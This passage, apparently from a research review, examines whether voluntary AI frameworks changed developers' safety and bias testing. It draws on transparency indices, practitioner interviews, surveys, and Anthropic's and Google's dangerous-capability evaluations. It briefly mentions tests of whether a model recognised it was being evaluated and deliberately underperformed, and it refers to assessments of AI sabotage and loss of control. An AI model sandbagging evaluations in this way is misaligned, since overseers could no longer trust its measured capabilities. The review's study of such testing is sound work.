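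The researchers found declines within individual companies, so new companies that report little can't be the only reason the average fell. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Google and Anthropic showed similar declines.

All three companies signed the White House pledge in July 2023, and the pledge called for public reports that discuss effects on "fairness and bias". The NIST framework covers both fairness and environmental impact. Reporting on these subjects still got worse, whereas the usual worry about voluntary frameworks is that they improve reporting without changing the tests. The frameworks did not prevent this decline, but it might have been larger without them.

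Developers may have moved their effort from bias to weapons and cyberattacks, which their own frontier safety frameworks emphasise. The study can't confirm this because Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, which dealt with dangers outside the seven subjects. How well a company scores also depends heavily on the subject. Anthropic scored 80% on the White House indicators, but its release reports averaged only 0.51 out of 3 on social effects and included nothing on environmental costs for any of nine models. xAI, which signed the Seoul commitments, scored zero on all seven subjects for all three of its models.

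### What developers told the interviewers

To learn why reporting was so thin, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September 2025, for 45 to 90 minutes each. All ten had been directly involved in developing, evaluating or governing models. Some described decisions not to publish and others described decisions not to test, a difference the scores don't capture.

An interviewee from a for-profit developer said that environmental impact had become a touchy subject, and that companies that did not want to look bad "just don't report anything". Such a company may still know exactly how much energy its models use. Another for-profit interviewee said that developers considered bias to a reasonable extent but did not prioritize it, and that they downplayed it in the current political climate. This could mean that developers run fewer tests, publicize their tests less, or both.

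The same person said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Voluntary frameworks are not on this list, but they could still matter indirectly. If a large customer refused to buy models from companies that ignored the NIST framework, for instance, following it would support adoption. But a pledge that no customer or regulator insisted on would give this developer little reason to run a test. This is one person's account, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample was small and did not represent smaller organisations or most of the world's regions.

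Other interviews fit this account reasonably well. Several interviewees said sensitive content receives the most attention because companies worry about damage to their reputation if a model produces something offensive. Toxicity already has a place in corporate risk management, they explained, whereas bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputation. They also said sensitive content is easier to define and measure. One interviewee cited regulatory requirements and risk reduction as reasons for testing, so that a company could make an informed decision based on its own risk tolerance.

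Some gaps come from a lack of methods or staff rather than from weak incentives. One interviewee complained that most of the seven subjects lacked meaningful evaluations and that new ones took a long time to design. Another said their non-profit lacked the research staff. These problems affect privacy and labour conditions most, since developers have few reliable methods to adopt. They are a much weaker explanation for the fall in environmental reporting, because developers had already shown in 2022 that they could do such reporting.

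### A transparency index with a moving scale

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a wider range of disclosures, from training data to the effects of a model after release. The December 2025 edition scored thirteen companies, each on one flagship model. The models listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 3. Developers have since replaced all three, so the scores describe the industry in 2025.

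The indicators changed, so individual companies' falls are as hard to interpret as the drop in the average from 58 to about 41. Meta dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, and Mistral lost 37 points, while Amazon lost only two. Harder questions might explain a small drop for every company, but they are less likely to explain why Meta and Mistral fell so much further than the others. Meta submitted its own report in 2025, so its fall can't be explained by researchers having to search for the information themselves.

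Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclose evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but often with too few details for anyone to repeat a test. Only some companies allowed outside evaluators to assess a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the questions may score well by reproducing memorized answers, so without this information a reader cannot tell whether a result reflects ability or memorization.

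A high score for transparency does not imply thorough safety testing. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. In the White House study, it received no credit for red-teaming, and none for safety evaluations because it had published no results on weapons. The two studies looked at different versions of IBM's Granite model, but their results differ mainly because they measured different things. IBM published far more than its rivals about how it built its model, but less about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

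The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored in the middle, well below IBM. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. If so, public scoring may lead the worst performers to improve to a respectable level without leading any company to go further.

The index also compares companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary framework, with companies that did not. Signatories scored slightly higher. Most of the difference came from information about what happens after a model's release, such as the company's rules for users, rather than about how companies build or test their models. Selection bias could account for a slight difference among thirteen companies. Even if signing the code caused the difference, the effect would mostly be on documentation.

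### When the report comes late

A tested model can also appear untested if its developer publishes the model card after release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card in April. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. Both cards reported safety tests, but a researcher who looked for either card before it was published would have found nothing and could have given the company a zero.

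The companies may have tested their models even where cards were missing. Unless a late card gives the dates of the tests, readers can't tell whether staff ran them before release or hurried to run them afterwards. Either way, the delay means customers and outside researchers have to decide how far to trust a new model before they have seen any results.

### How far up the four levels does this evidence reach?

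The public record is strongest at the second level, which is whether a company ran a test at all. OpenAI's system card for o1 and Anthropic's addendum on Claude 3.5 report how named models did on tests for severe dangers, and such documents would be hard to write without having run the tests. The only evidence for Salesforce's 19 exercises is the company's own statement.

At the third level, how companies test, most developers publish too little about their methods to allow a before-and-after comparison. The series on Meta comes closest because it follows one company across several models. But it tracks how much detail Meta published about its tests, and Meta could have published less without changing the tests themselves.

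The public record shows very little at the fourth level, where a result has to change a decision. Five companies satisfied a White House indicator on adversarial testing "used to determine appropriateness of deployment", but they only had to publish the results, not show that the results had affected a release. Another indicator covered whether a company gave its trust and safety team enough resources and authority to deal with risks, and only Google and Inflection earned that point. Google had described reviews by its team before launch, and Inflection had authorised its team to block malicious users. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, neither company gave an example of a launch that its team had stopped or delayed. The clearest sign of a result leading to action comes from Wan and colleagues, who note that multiple companies said they needed safeguards to reduce biological risks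 to an acceptable level before release.

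## What do practitioners say decides which evaluations are run and used?

Published documents seldom show why a company ran a test or what it did with the result. The people who do the testing can describe both, and researchers have interviewed or surveyed several hundred people who build software with AI. Most build products on a model that someone else trained, so their accounts are good evidence about testing in ordinary companies but only indirect evidence about frontier developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

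### How product teams test

The most detailed recent account is *Results-Actionability Gap* by van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026). Between February and May 2025 they interviewed 19 people who develop products that use language models, including a healthcare tool that transcribes and summarises speech, a legal research system and voice assistants for cars. The interviewees' employers ranged from start-ups with fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies. Interviewees could usually change the model's instructions or the documents it drew on, but not the model itself. They therefore tested the product as a whole, and one called public benchmarks "bordering on useless" for this purpose.

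The researchers identified ten practices.

| Practice | What it involves | Interviewees, of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal "vibe checks" | Trying the product out and judging its answers by feel | 12 |
| User feedback | Ratings, interviews and watching people use the product | 17 |
| Expert review | Specialists, such as lawyers, judge answers throughout development | 15 |
| Automated tests | Standard scores, public leaderboards or a second model as judge | 13 |
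| Defining criteria | Turning a vague aim such as "useful" into something testable | 14 |
| Choosing metrics | Picking measures that the team can act on and explain | 14 |
| Building reusable tools | Replacing one-off checks with standard tests | 11 |
| Reaching agreement | Meetings to settle what the team is measuring | 13 |
| Keeping records | Writing down methods and the reasons for them | 6 |
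| Arguing for evaluation | Winning money, time and attention for testing | 10 |

Record-keeping was the least common practice. Voluntary frameworks call for extensive documentation, so a company could satisfy much of a framework by writing down checks that its staff already make. An outsider who relied on documents would also miss most of the testing these teams do.

Interviewees often chose a measure because colleagues would understand it. A data scientist used the F1 score, a standard measure of how accurately a system sorts items into categories, because it gave everyone a single number, even if they did not know what the number meant. A designer of voice systems for cars said that, early in a project, user tests mattered only so far as they helped win internal funding. Others picked measures they could do something to improve.

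Legal compliance was also a motive. One interviewee mentioned the EU AI Act, the only outside rule that van der Maden and colleagues name as a reason for testing. Nobody they quote cites the NIST framework, an ISO standard or a government pledge. This is only weak evidence that frameworks don't matter, because the interviewers asked about methods and organisational pressures in general. But it fits with Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues' interviews on social impacts, in which one developer said tests are often run only if they help the business or regulation requires them.

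### A score that nobody knew how to use

One of the 19 interviewees worked on AI governance for a large company's case-management software. She discovered that her colleagues meant different things by "evaluation", so she held a meeting to sort this out. The group considered relevance too hard to measure and settled on "groundedness", meaning whether the documents a customer supplied support the product's answer. Product managers could understand this measure, and it was the one people objected to least.

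She then asked what the company would do if the product scored 0.5. The developers did not want to answer and promised only to monitor trends. When she asked whether the company would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody replied. "We're collecting data without a plan for what we're going to do with it," she told the researchers, adding that the company might ignore results it disliked.

Van der Maden and colleagues call this inability to turn results into improvements the results-actionability gap. Seventeen of the 19 interviewees described it, and the researchers attribute it mainly to the difficulty of diagnosing problems. A low groundedness score might mean that the product's search function fetched the wrong documents, that the model didn't use the right ones, or that its instructions led it to guess, and the score would be the same in each case. Comments from users can be just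 as hard to act on. A young Black woman told the makers of a training chatbot that it seemed patronising. They accepted the criticism but couldn't tell from it whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona or the length of its answers.

Knowing what caused a score of 0.5 would have solved only part of the case-management company's problem, because the company had no rule about whether 0.5 was bad enough to withdraw the product. A voluntary framework could help a company set such a rule. NIST tells organisations to determine their risk tolerance, and the frontier developers' policies attach consequences to thresholds, but neither kind of document would help an engineer find the fault.

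A rule also needs someone with the authority to enforce it. A data scientist at another large company said that when evaluators report problems late in development, colleagues release the product anyway and promise to fix the problems later, but nobody then invests in fixing them. The evaluation found problems but didn't change the decision, which is close to what Bromley and Powell mean by means–ends decoupling.

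### What might close the gap

Van der Maden and colleagues recommend three strategies, which they draw from the more successful teams and from earlier research.

- **Plan the tests along with the product.** The same data scientist uses a method from safety engineering called system-theoretic process analysis. His team lists the outcomes it wants to avoid, identifies hazards that could lead to them, and turns these into requirements for the product. Every test corresponds to a requirement, so a failed test shows which requirement the product does not meet.
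- **Keep a running record of what goes wrong.** Some teams held weekly half-hour meetings to update their criteria. They also asked experts to explain why an answer was bad instead of just marking it wrong. One team reported that its records had saved weeks of work.
- **Change one thing at a time.** The team alters only the instructions, for example, and measures the effect before it touches anything else. It then keeps or reverses the change.

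The first strategy resembles the NIST framework, under which an organisation maps its risks before it chooses measurements. A team that followed NIST carefully might therefore get more usable results. But the evidence for all three strategies is thin, because the researchers relied on what interviewees told them and did not compare the results of teams that did and did not use each strategy. The third is closer to advice than to an observed success, since the interviewee the researchers cite for it was on a team that often threw everything out and started again because it could not isolate a problem.

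The researchers also defend informal checks. They see judging answers by feel as a necessary adaptation to systems whose output varies and often has no single correct form, and they think researchers should help teams do it more systematically. This is plausible for a writing assistant, but much less reassuring for a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, where outsiders need to know what the testers did. Only three of the twelve people who described vibe checks could explain at all clearly what they did during them.

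These accounts may already be somewhat dated. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of AI agents for software engineering, notes that interview studies of AI-based software predate the shift to agents, which carry out long tasks using other software. Any of an agent's many steps can go wrong, so tracing a poor result to its cause has probably become harder.

### A compulsory review at Microsoft

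An earlier study shows more clearly what happens when a company makes testing a condition of release. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Nahar, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 26 people at Microsoft who were adding language models to its products, then emailed a survey to 12,878 employees. Of the 332 responses, 182 covered work on language models. The response rate was below 3%, so the survey's percentages may not represent Microsoft's developers as a whole.

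Respondents reported problems similar to those van der Maden and colleagues later found elsewhere. About 77% said that testing took manual effort, 47% said that teams chose metrics ad hoc, and 36% said that they lacked proper evaluation mechanisms or used them inconsistently. Half had used a language model to grade another model's answers, although two thirds agreed that such grading was unreliable. Nahar and colleagues found teams using it even where a simple mechanical check would have been more suitable, such as testing whether generated code had valid syntax.

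But Microsoft did require its teams to test. Before releasing any feature that used a language model, they needed approval from the company's internal Deployment Safety Board, which confirmed that they had followed its standard checks for responsible AI. They had to apply again after any significant change, such as switching to a new model. An engineer said that after such a change, the team reran its evaluations, red-teamed the feature and obtained the board's approval before comparing the new version with the old one on real users. A manager said that this testing and approval affected how quickly the team could release updates.

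This is the clearest example in these interviews of an internal rule that leads people to run tests, and it also shows how a requirement can become routine. One engineer's team had moved all its red-teaming into the software it used for other evaluations, because a release generally needed both. Another team was trying to run its responsible-AI tests every week, with new tools that would automate them.

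The example is limited evidence about voluntary frameworks. Nahar and colleagues do not trace the board to the NIST framework or to the White House commitments, which Microsoft signed in 2023. They also do not compare testing before and after Microsoft created the board, or describe a feature that the board rejected. The board's approval may have depended on good results, or mainly on evidence that the team had completed the required steps.

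The survey also doesn't show how widely teams followed the process. Approval was mandatory, yet only 48% of respondents reported using red-teaming. Some teams may have skipped it, which would be policy–practice decoupling. But a separate group may have done the red-teaming, or the respondent's feature may not have been close to release. One interviewee described several layers of red teams, some well above the product team, so an individual engineer could easily have had no part in the work.

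### Familiar metrics

Where no board requires particular tests, people tend to run the ones their field already uses. Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, interviewed 18 practitioners who worked on natural language generation (systems that write or rewrite text) and surveyed 61, about half of whom were academics. The study appeared several months before ChatGPT, so it records the field's habits before language models became mass products.

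Existing standards and practices were among the top three considerations guiding evaluations for 55% of respondents. The interviews suggest that these were mostly customary benchmarks and metrics, not risk frameworks. Only 29% ranked maintaining performance in real use that highly, although 46% of those outside academia did. 77% of respondents aimed, among other goals, to report results in a paper, which gave them a reason to choose tests that reviewers would recognise. Many adopted metrics developed for other tasks, and 54% thought it good practice to use as many automatic metrics as possible.

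These habits limited fairness testing. Only 20% of respondents systematically measured fairness problems other than toxic language, even though many interviewees worried about harm. One interviewee said reviewers asked how many benchmarks a model had run on, but not whether it was more biased than other models. Some thought fairness mattered only for systems the public would use, or left it to whoever later built the product. Others wanted to test for it but had no ready-made metric that a busy product team could apply.

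A framework might therefore change more by supplying a usable test than by adding another risk to a list. Zhou and colleagues warn that people may then adopt a convenient metric before anyone has checked that it measures the right thing.

Van der Maden and colleagues misstate some of these earlier figures. They report that 77% of Zhou's respondents evaluated primarily for academic papers, but 77% is the share who named papers as one of their goals. They also report that only 36.3% of Microsoft's teams had proper evaluation mechanisms, but 36.3% is the share of respondents who reported problems with those mechanisms. The original figures still show a lot of improvised testing, but the second correction makes Microsoft look considerably better.

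Results on familiar benchmarks are often not comparable, though they are supposed to be. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 12 people who evaluate AI systems, build with them or work on policy. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted to know whether they could rerun a test. The policy participants all wanted to know who had reported the result and whether that party was independent.

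Public results rarely satisfy the first of these demands. The same researchers collected about 102,000 reported scores and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to rerun the test. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported a score on the same measure, and in about half of these the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. These are public benchmark results, so they are weak evidence about developers' internal tests for dangerous abilities. But they do suggest that a manager or official would often be unwise to base a decision on a published score.

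### What executives report

Surveys of organisations cover far more companies than the interviews, but in much less detail. Researchers at Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture surveyed executives at 1,000 organisations in February and March 2024 for *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024). The organisations came from about 20 industries and all had annual revenue of at least $500 million, so typical respondents were large companies that use AI rather than laboratories that develop it.

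The researchers gave each organisation two scores out of 100. The organisational score covered matters such as policies, assigned roles and risk-management processes. The operational score covered measures applied to the company's AI systems, including red-teaming, test cases and protection against attacks. The top level began at 87.5 points, and 9% of companies reached it on the organisational score, compared with 0.8% on the operational score. No company reached it on both. The average operational score was about 35, and 7% of companies scored zero.

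Reuel, Connolly and colleagues conclude that companies adopt policies faster than they carry them out, and warn that outsiders may overestimate how well prepared these companies are. Theories of decoupling would predict this gap, but part of it comes from how the researchers calculated the scores. On the organisational side, a company earned partial credit for partial progress, in steps of 25 points, while on the operational side it earned 100 points for each measure it required for all relevant systems and nothing for any other answer.

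Suppose a company is still rolling out both a risk-management framework and all its operational measures, such as red-teaming and test cases. The partly introduced framework earns 75 points on that organisational question, while the partly introduced operational measures earn zero. The company then appears to have a policy that it isn't putting into practice, even though it has made similar progress on both. Some real gap probably remains, since an average of 35 means that companies had fully introduced only about a third of the measures relevant to them. But the size of that gap is much less certain than the contrast between 9% and 0.8% implies.

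Executives also tended to think that testing was someone else's job, and 88% of those surveyed believed that the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products, were responsible for mitigating the risks of generative AI. But the product teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed found that general tests of a model reveal little about how it will behave in a particular product. If a company relies on the developer's tests and the developer can't foresee the company's product, some risks will go untested even if both have adopted a framework.

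A newer McKinsey survey suggests modest progress. *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports an average responsible-AI maturity score of 2.3 among about 500 organisations surveyed in December 2025 and January 2026, up from 2.0 in McKinsey's previous survey. *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes that earlier survey, which covered more than 750 leaders and used a scale from 0 to 4. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because McKinsey has since added a fifth dimension, on the control of AI agents. McKinsey also sells advice on AI, so it has a commercial interest in finding that companies are improving but still need help.

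Organisations that gave someone clear responsibility for responsible AI averaged 2.6 on McKinsey's score, against 1.8 for those that did not. This agrees with the interviews, in which tests that nobody was responsible for tended to have no effect. But governance is one of the dimensions McKinsey scores, so clear responsibility may raise the score partly by definition. For almost every type of risk, fewer organisations were working to reduce it than considered it relevant. Respondents also thought some regulatory frameworks had become less influential, which McKinsey interprets as a shift towards commercial motives.

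Neither survey measures the adoption of a framework separately from the testing it is supposed to bring about. Stanford and Accenture did not ask companies whether they followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, and McKinsey's results do not show which tests companies ran. A survey that measured both would also need answers from the people who run the tests, since executives may know their company's policy better than they know how testing is done.

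### Does reading a code of ethics change decisions?

All the evidence so far comes from people describing their own work, with no control group. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, ran a controlled experiment on a simpler kind of voluntary document, the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for people in computing. They recruited 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

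Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, most adapted from dilemmas that developers had discussed online. In one, which resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the question was whether to write software that would cheat an official test. For each scenario, participants chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

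The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or for professionals. The result did not change when the researchers excluded students who had barely looked at the background material.

The samples were small, so the code may still have had an effect. In one scenario about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those who did not, but even that gap was not statistically significant. It may well have been chance, since students showed almost no difference in the same scenario, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, with several finding fewer unethical choices among people who had a code.

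The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested what the text of a code adds to a general statement of good intentions. It measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. All 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal declined to write the cheating software, and they were significantly less willing to do so than the other students. The researchers suggest that concrete examples of harm may influence developers more than a code does. But they did not randomly assign knowledge of the scandal, and students who follow such news may differ in other ways.

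The finding applies best to clauses that leave the decision to an individual's judgment, such as a promise to test "as appropriate". An engineer who reads such a clause is in much the same position as a participant who read the ACM code. The finding applies poorly to a framework that comes with staff, a budget and the power to hold up a release. Microsoft's engineers could not release the feature without the board's approval, so they had a reason to rerun their tests whether or not they found the company's principles persuasive.

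## What did safety frameworks change in the leading developers' own testing?

If frameworks change testing anywhere, they should have changed it at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all have safety staff and senior officials who carry out their frameworks. The best argument that they did is that testing for dangerous capabilities became regular. In early 2023 the companies did this testing mostly in separate projects. By 2026 they had rules on when to test and levels for judging the results.

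### Before and after

The table compares each company's arrangements in 2026 with tests it ran before it had a framework. Google's later row describes a report on a particular model, but the later rows for Anthropic and OpenAI describe policies, which are evidence of what the companies promised to do rather than what they did.

| Developer and date | Risks | Elicitation | Trigger for a new round | Outside testers |
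|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4, March 2023 | Weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, alongside bias, privacy and other harms | Experts also tried early versions with less safety training | No published rule | More than 50 experts; Alignment Research Center |
| OpenAI, policy in early August 2026 | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | A version that hardly ever refuses, with the best available scaffolding | Each covered deployment | When OpenAI thinks deeper testing is warranted and feasible |
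| Anthropic, Claude 2, July 2023 | Mainly bias, honesty and harmful answers; biology in a separate project | Over 150 hours of work with biology experts in that project | No published rule | Biosecurity experts; Alignment Research Center, on an earlier model |
| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | "Significant effort", with no fixed methods | A report every three to six months, and extra analysis for much more capable models | Where appropriate |
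| Google, Gemini 1.0, December 2023 to March 2024 | Persuasion and deception, cyberattacks, self-replication, reasoning about itself | Scaffolding that let the model act as an agent | No published rule | A small set of independent groups |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, automated research | A general method, with separate accounts for cyber and manipulation | Before first external deployment, under its policy | Independent tests on weapons, cyber and manipulation |

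The frameworks changed the list of tested risks less than their supporters might expect, because developers were already testing for several of them. OpenAI had experts question GPT-4 about weapons and cyberattacks nine months before it published its framework. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. Google DeepMind published its tests of Gemini 1.0 two months before its framework. These included tests of persuasion, although the company did not add a critical level for harmful manipulation to the framework until September 2025.

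The larger change, shown in the trigger column, is that all three companies adopted published rules on when to repeat their tests. None had such a rule for its early tests, so outsiders could not have told whether a new round was overdue.

Google offers a fairly clear example of a new clause followed by a new assessment. In April 2026 it introduced tracked capability levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these trigger assessment and mitigation when a risk becomes significant but before it reaches a critical level. Six months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) included assessments against these levels for weapons and loss of control. It also included "holistic" assessments of loss of control and automated research, a type Google DeepMind (2025) had described when it revised the framework that September. The company may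 have planned these assessments first and written the clauses to match, but the order of publication at least fits the idea that the framework caused them.

The weapons chapter also has a section on whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately did badly. This elicitation problem hardly arose with the models of 2023. Part of the growth in testing therefore reflects models becoming more capable, and a company with no framework would also have had reason to test for this problem.

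Google's record was worse a year earlier. Google DeepMind (2025) said in February that it had applied its framework when evaluating Gemini 2.0. It then published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late, although it had promised at the Seoul summit to disclose its models' capabilities and risk assessments. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had been tested before release. Kahn and Nolan, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that an AI governance expert called the card "meager". If the spokesperson was right, the framework may have affected the tests even though Google failed to keep its promise of disclosure, whereas the usual suspicion is that voluntary commitments lead to disclosure without changing the tests.

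### Anthropic's rule on how often to test

A rule about when to test is easier to trace than a list of risks. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training computation adjusted for improvements in method) and every three months. The three-month interval was meant to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the policy's second version, quotes the original wording.

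Anthropic ran the tests, but it admitted in its evaluation report on Claude 3, the model family it released in March 2024, that it had probably drawn out much less than the models' full ability. Its method of removing refusals might have damaged the abilities it wanted to measure, and its prompts and scaffolding were "likely far from optimal", especially for weapons. On the four levels set out earlier, the company had reached the second, running the test, but was doing poorly on the third.

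In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. Its public log of policy changes lists four ways the company had fallen short (Anthropic, 2026).

- It finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Staff used the extra time to improve elicitation.
- It replaced the tasks named in the policy for testing autonomy with others that it thought better, without updating the policy. Anthropic blamed ambiguous wording.
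- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. One is best-of-N, in which the model tries several times and the testers keep its best attempt. Another is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.
- In one area, the tests were not designed to show a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that a model with six times the effective compute would still fall short of the threshold. With such a buffer, a model could grow fourfold before its next test and still be safe. Anthropic said that its methods could not predict this with confidence.

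The company then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the three-month rule had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing". This complaint is probably the best single piece of evidence that a framework changed a developer's testing, because a rule that staff ignored could not have taken time away from other work. The effect was partly bad, though, since staff spent time on keeping tests on schedule that they could have spent on better tests.

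### Why a missed deadline is good evidence

Anthropic could discover that its tests finished three days late only because it had a deadline, a record of when they finished, and somebody who compared the two. Outsiders see the same clean record whether a company keeps its rule, never checks, or has a rule too vague to break.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a company that tracks its deadlines reports a small lapse in 30% of years, while one that does not track them reports a lapse in 5%. If an observer initially thinks the two kinds of company are equally likely, a reported lapse raises the probability that the company tracks its deadlines from 50% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%. A year with no reported lapse lowers it to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95), or about 42%.

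The inference weakens if companies admit trivial faults in order to look honest. Anthropic chose which lapses to report and judged how much they mattered, and a three-day delay is not embarrassing. The missing elicitation techniques are a more damaging admission, because a test without them can miss the very ability it is meant to detect. Anthropic nevertheless described the risk of substantial under-elicitation as low. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* disputed this, citing what the company had written about Claude 3. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied that elicitation had been significantly incomplete, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken them across.

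Another exchange on the same page shows how hard it can be to establish a breach. The critic had accused Anthropic of treating a threshold from its policy as only an early warning, but withdrew the accusation after another reader checked the wording. The policy set the threshold at success on more than half of a broad class of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and Anthropic was using five such tasks as the early warning. But the reader thought five tasks were too few to give a reliable warning. A model that could do exactly half of all such tasks would, by chance, pass two or fewer of the five about half the time. Counting a task as passed if the model succeeded on one try in ten may have partly offset this.

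The revised rule was also harder to break, so a clean record under it means less than one under the old rule. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months of improvements had built up and, if so, to begin a full assessment. The critic noted that a company checking every two months could check at five and a half months, find nothing due, and not check again until seven and a half. The staff member thought the policy already promised a full assessment at least every six months. Another reader thought this was the intention but that the wording did not quite guarantee it, and the critic agreed.

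By 2026 the fixed interval applied to reports instead of tests. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), each Risk Report must cover the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The company also has 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has already analysed in public. It plans to commission an outside check of its compliance about once a year, but the check would cover only procedure, such as whether a report was late, so it would not identify weak tests.

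### Measuring AI's contribution to AI research

In the newest large area of testing, developers measure whether AI has begun to speed up AI development. Several frameworks set thresholds for this because rapid automated research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner than expected. Investors would also pay for this information.

Anthropic's threshold shows how difficult the measurement is. In 2024 the company estimated that, from 2018 to 2024, the computation used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms multiplied effective compute by a further 2.8 a year and improvements after training by roughly 3. Together, these give about 35-fold growth in effective compute each year. A model would cross the threshold if it brought two years of such progress in one year, a 35 × 35 increase, which Anthropic rounded to roughly 1,000-fold.

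The critic calculated that if computation still grew only 4.2-fold, this would require everything else to supply about 290-fold growth instead of the usual 8.4-fold. Because these gains multiply, non-compute progress would have to run at about 2.7 times its normal rate, rather than twice. A company also can't observe effective compute directly and has to infer it from noisy test scores.

In April 2026, after readers pointed out that the text was ambiguous, Anthropic clarified that its framework's threshold referred to a doubling of progress in AI's overall capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This does not necessarily mean that progress has doubled, because the extra code may be less useful and research may be limited by computing power.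 Anthropic published the figure outside its framework, and it does not establish whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's framework explicitly tied extra risk analysis to a research threshold, and this led to a report that the code count would not have produced. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgment than it would like. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to describe the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already committed to writing sabotage risk reports for later models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, without waiting for a definite crossing, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Later that month the company replaced the policy with one that relied less on fixed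 thresholds.

Google DeepMind's measurements are broader. In its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, the company found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that an internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

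An index can show whether progress has sped up, but not why. Argon scored above the trend, as it would at the start of an acceleration. Google credited this to more computation and organisational investment, which may well be right, but the index alone can't confirm it. The code figure shows how far people have left the process. If every change took equal effort and AI helped with nothing else, automating the other 12% would let the same staff produce at most 1 / 0.88 times as much, a gain of about 14%. But AI also speeds up the work that people still steer, so the true gain in coding could be much larger.

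Google would surely have measured some of this without a framework. Its chief executive had for years been publicising a related number, the share of new code written by AI. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, that share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the autumn of 2025. This is compatible with the 88%, since an engineer can steer a change that AI writes. But the publicised number rises whenever AI writes more of the code, and is weak evidence of whether people could leave the process altogether.

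Google also has a commercial motive to measure acceleration. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI creates better versions of itself, a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending (Efrati, *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'*). A company spending on that basis needs to know whether such self-improvement is happening. So Google would probably have wanted to measure acceleration even without the framework. The framework probably influenced which measures the company chose, made it compare the results with a danger level, and gave it a reason to publish a result that investors might find disappointing.

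The two audiences also reward different answers, because a finding of little acceleration keeps a model below a safety threshold and one of rapid acceleration helps justify the spending. In late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the lab, had described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities. That seems hard to reconcile with the October finding, but he may have been using the term loosely, for AI that helps scientists design and debug its successors. AI could also be contributing a great deal while progress stays on trend, if research would otherwise have slowed down. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right from the index and the interview alone.

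### Who else might have caused the tests?

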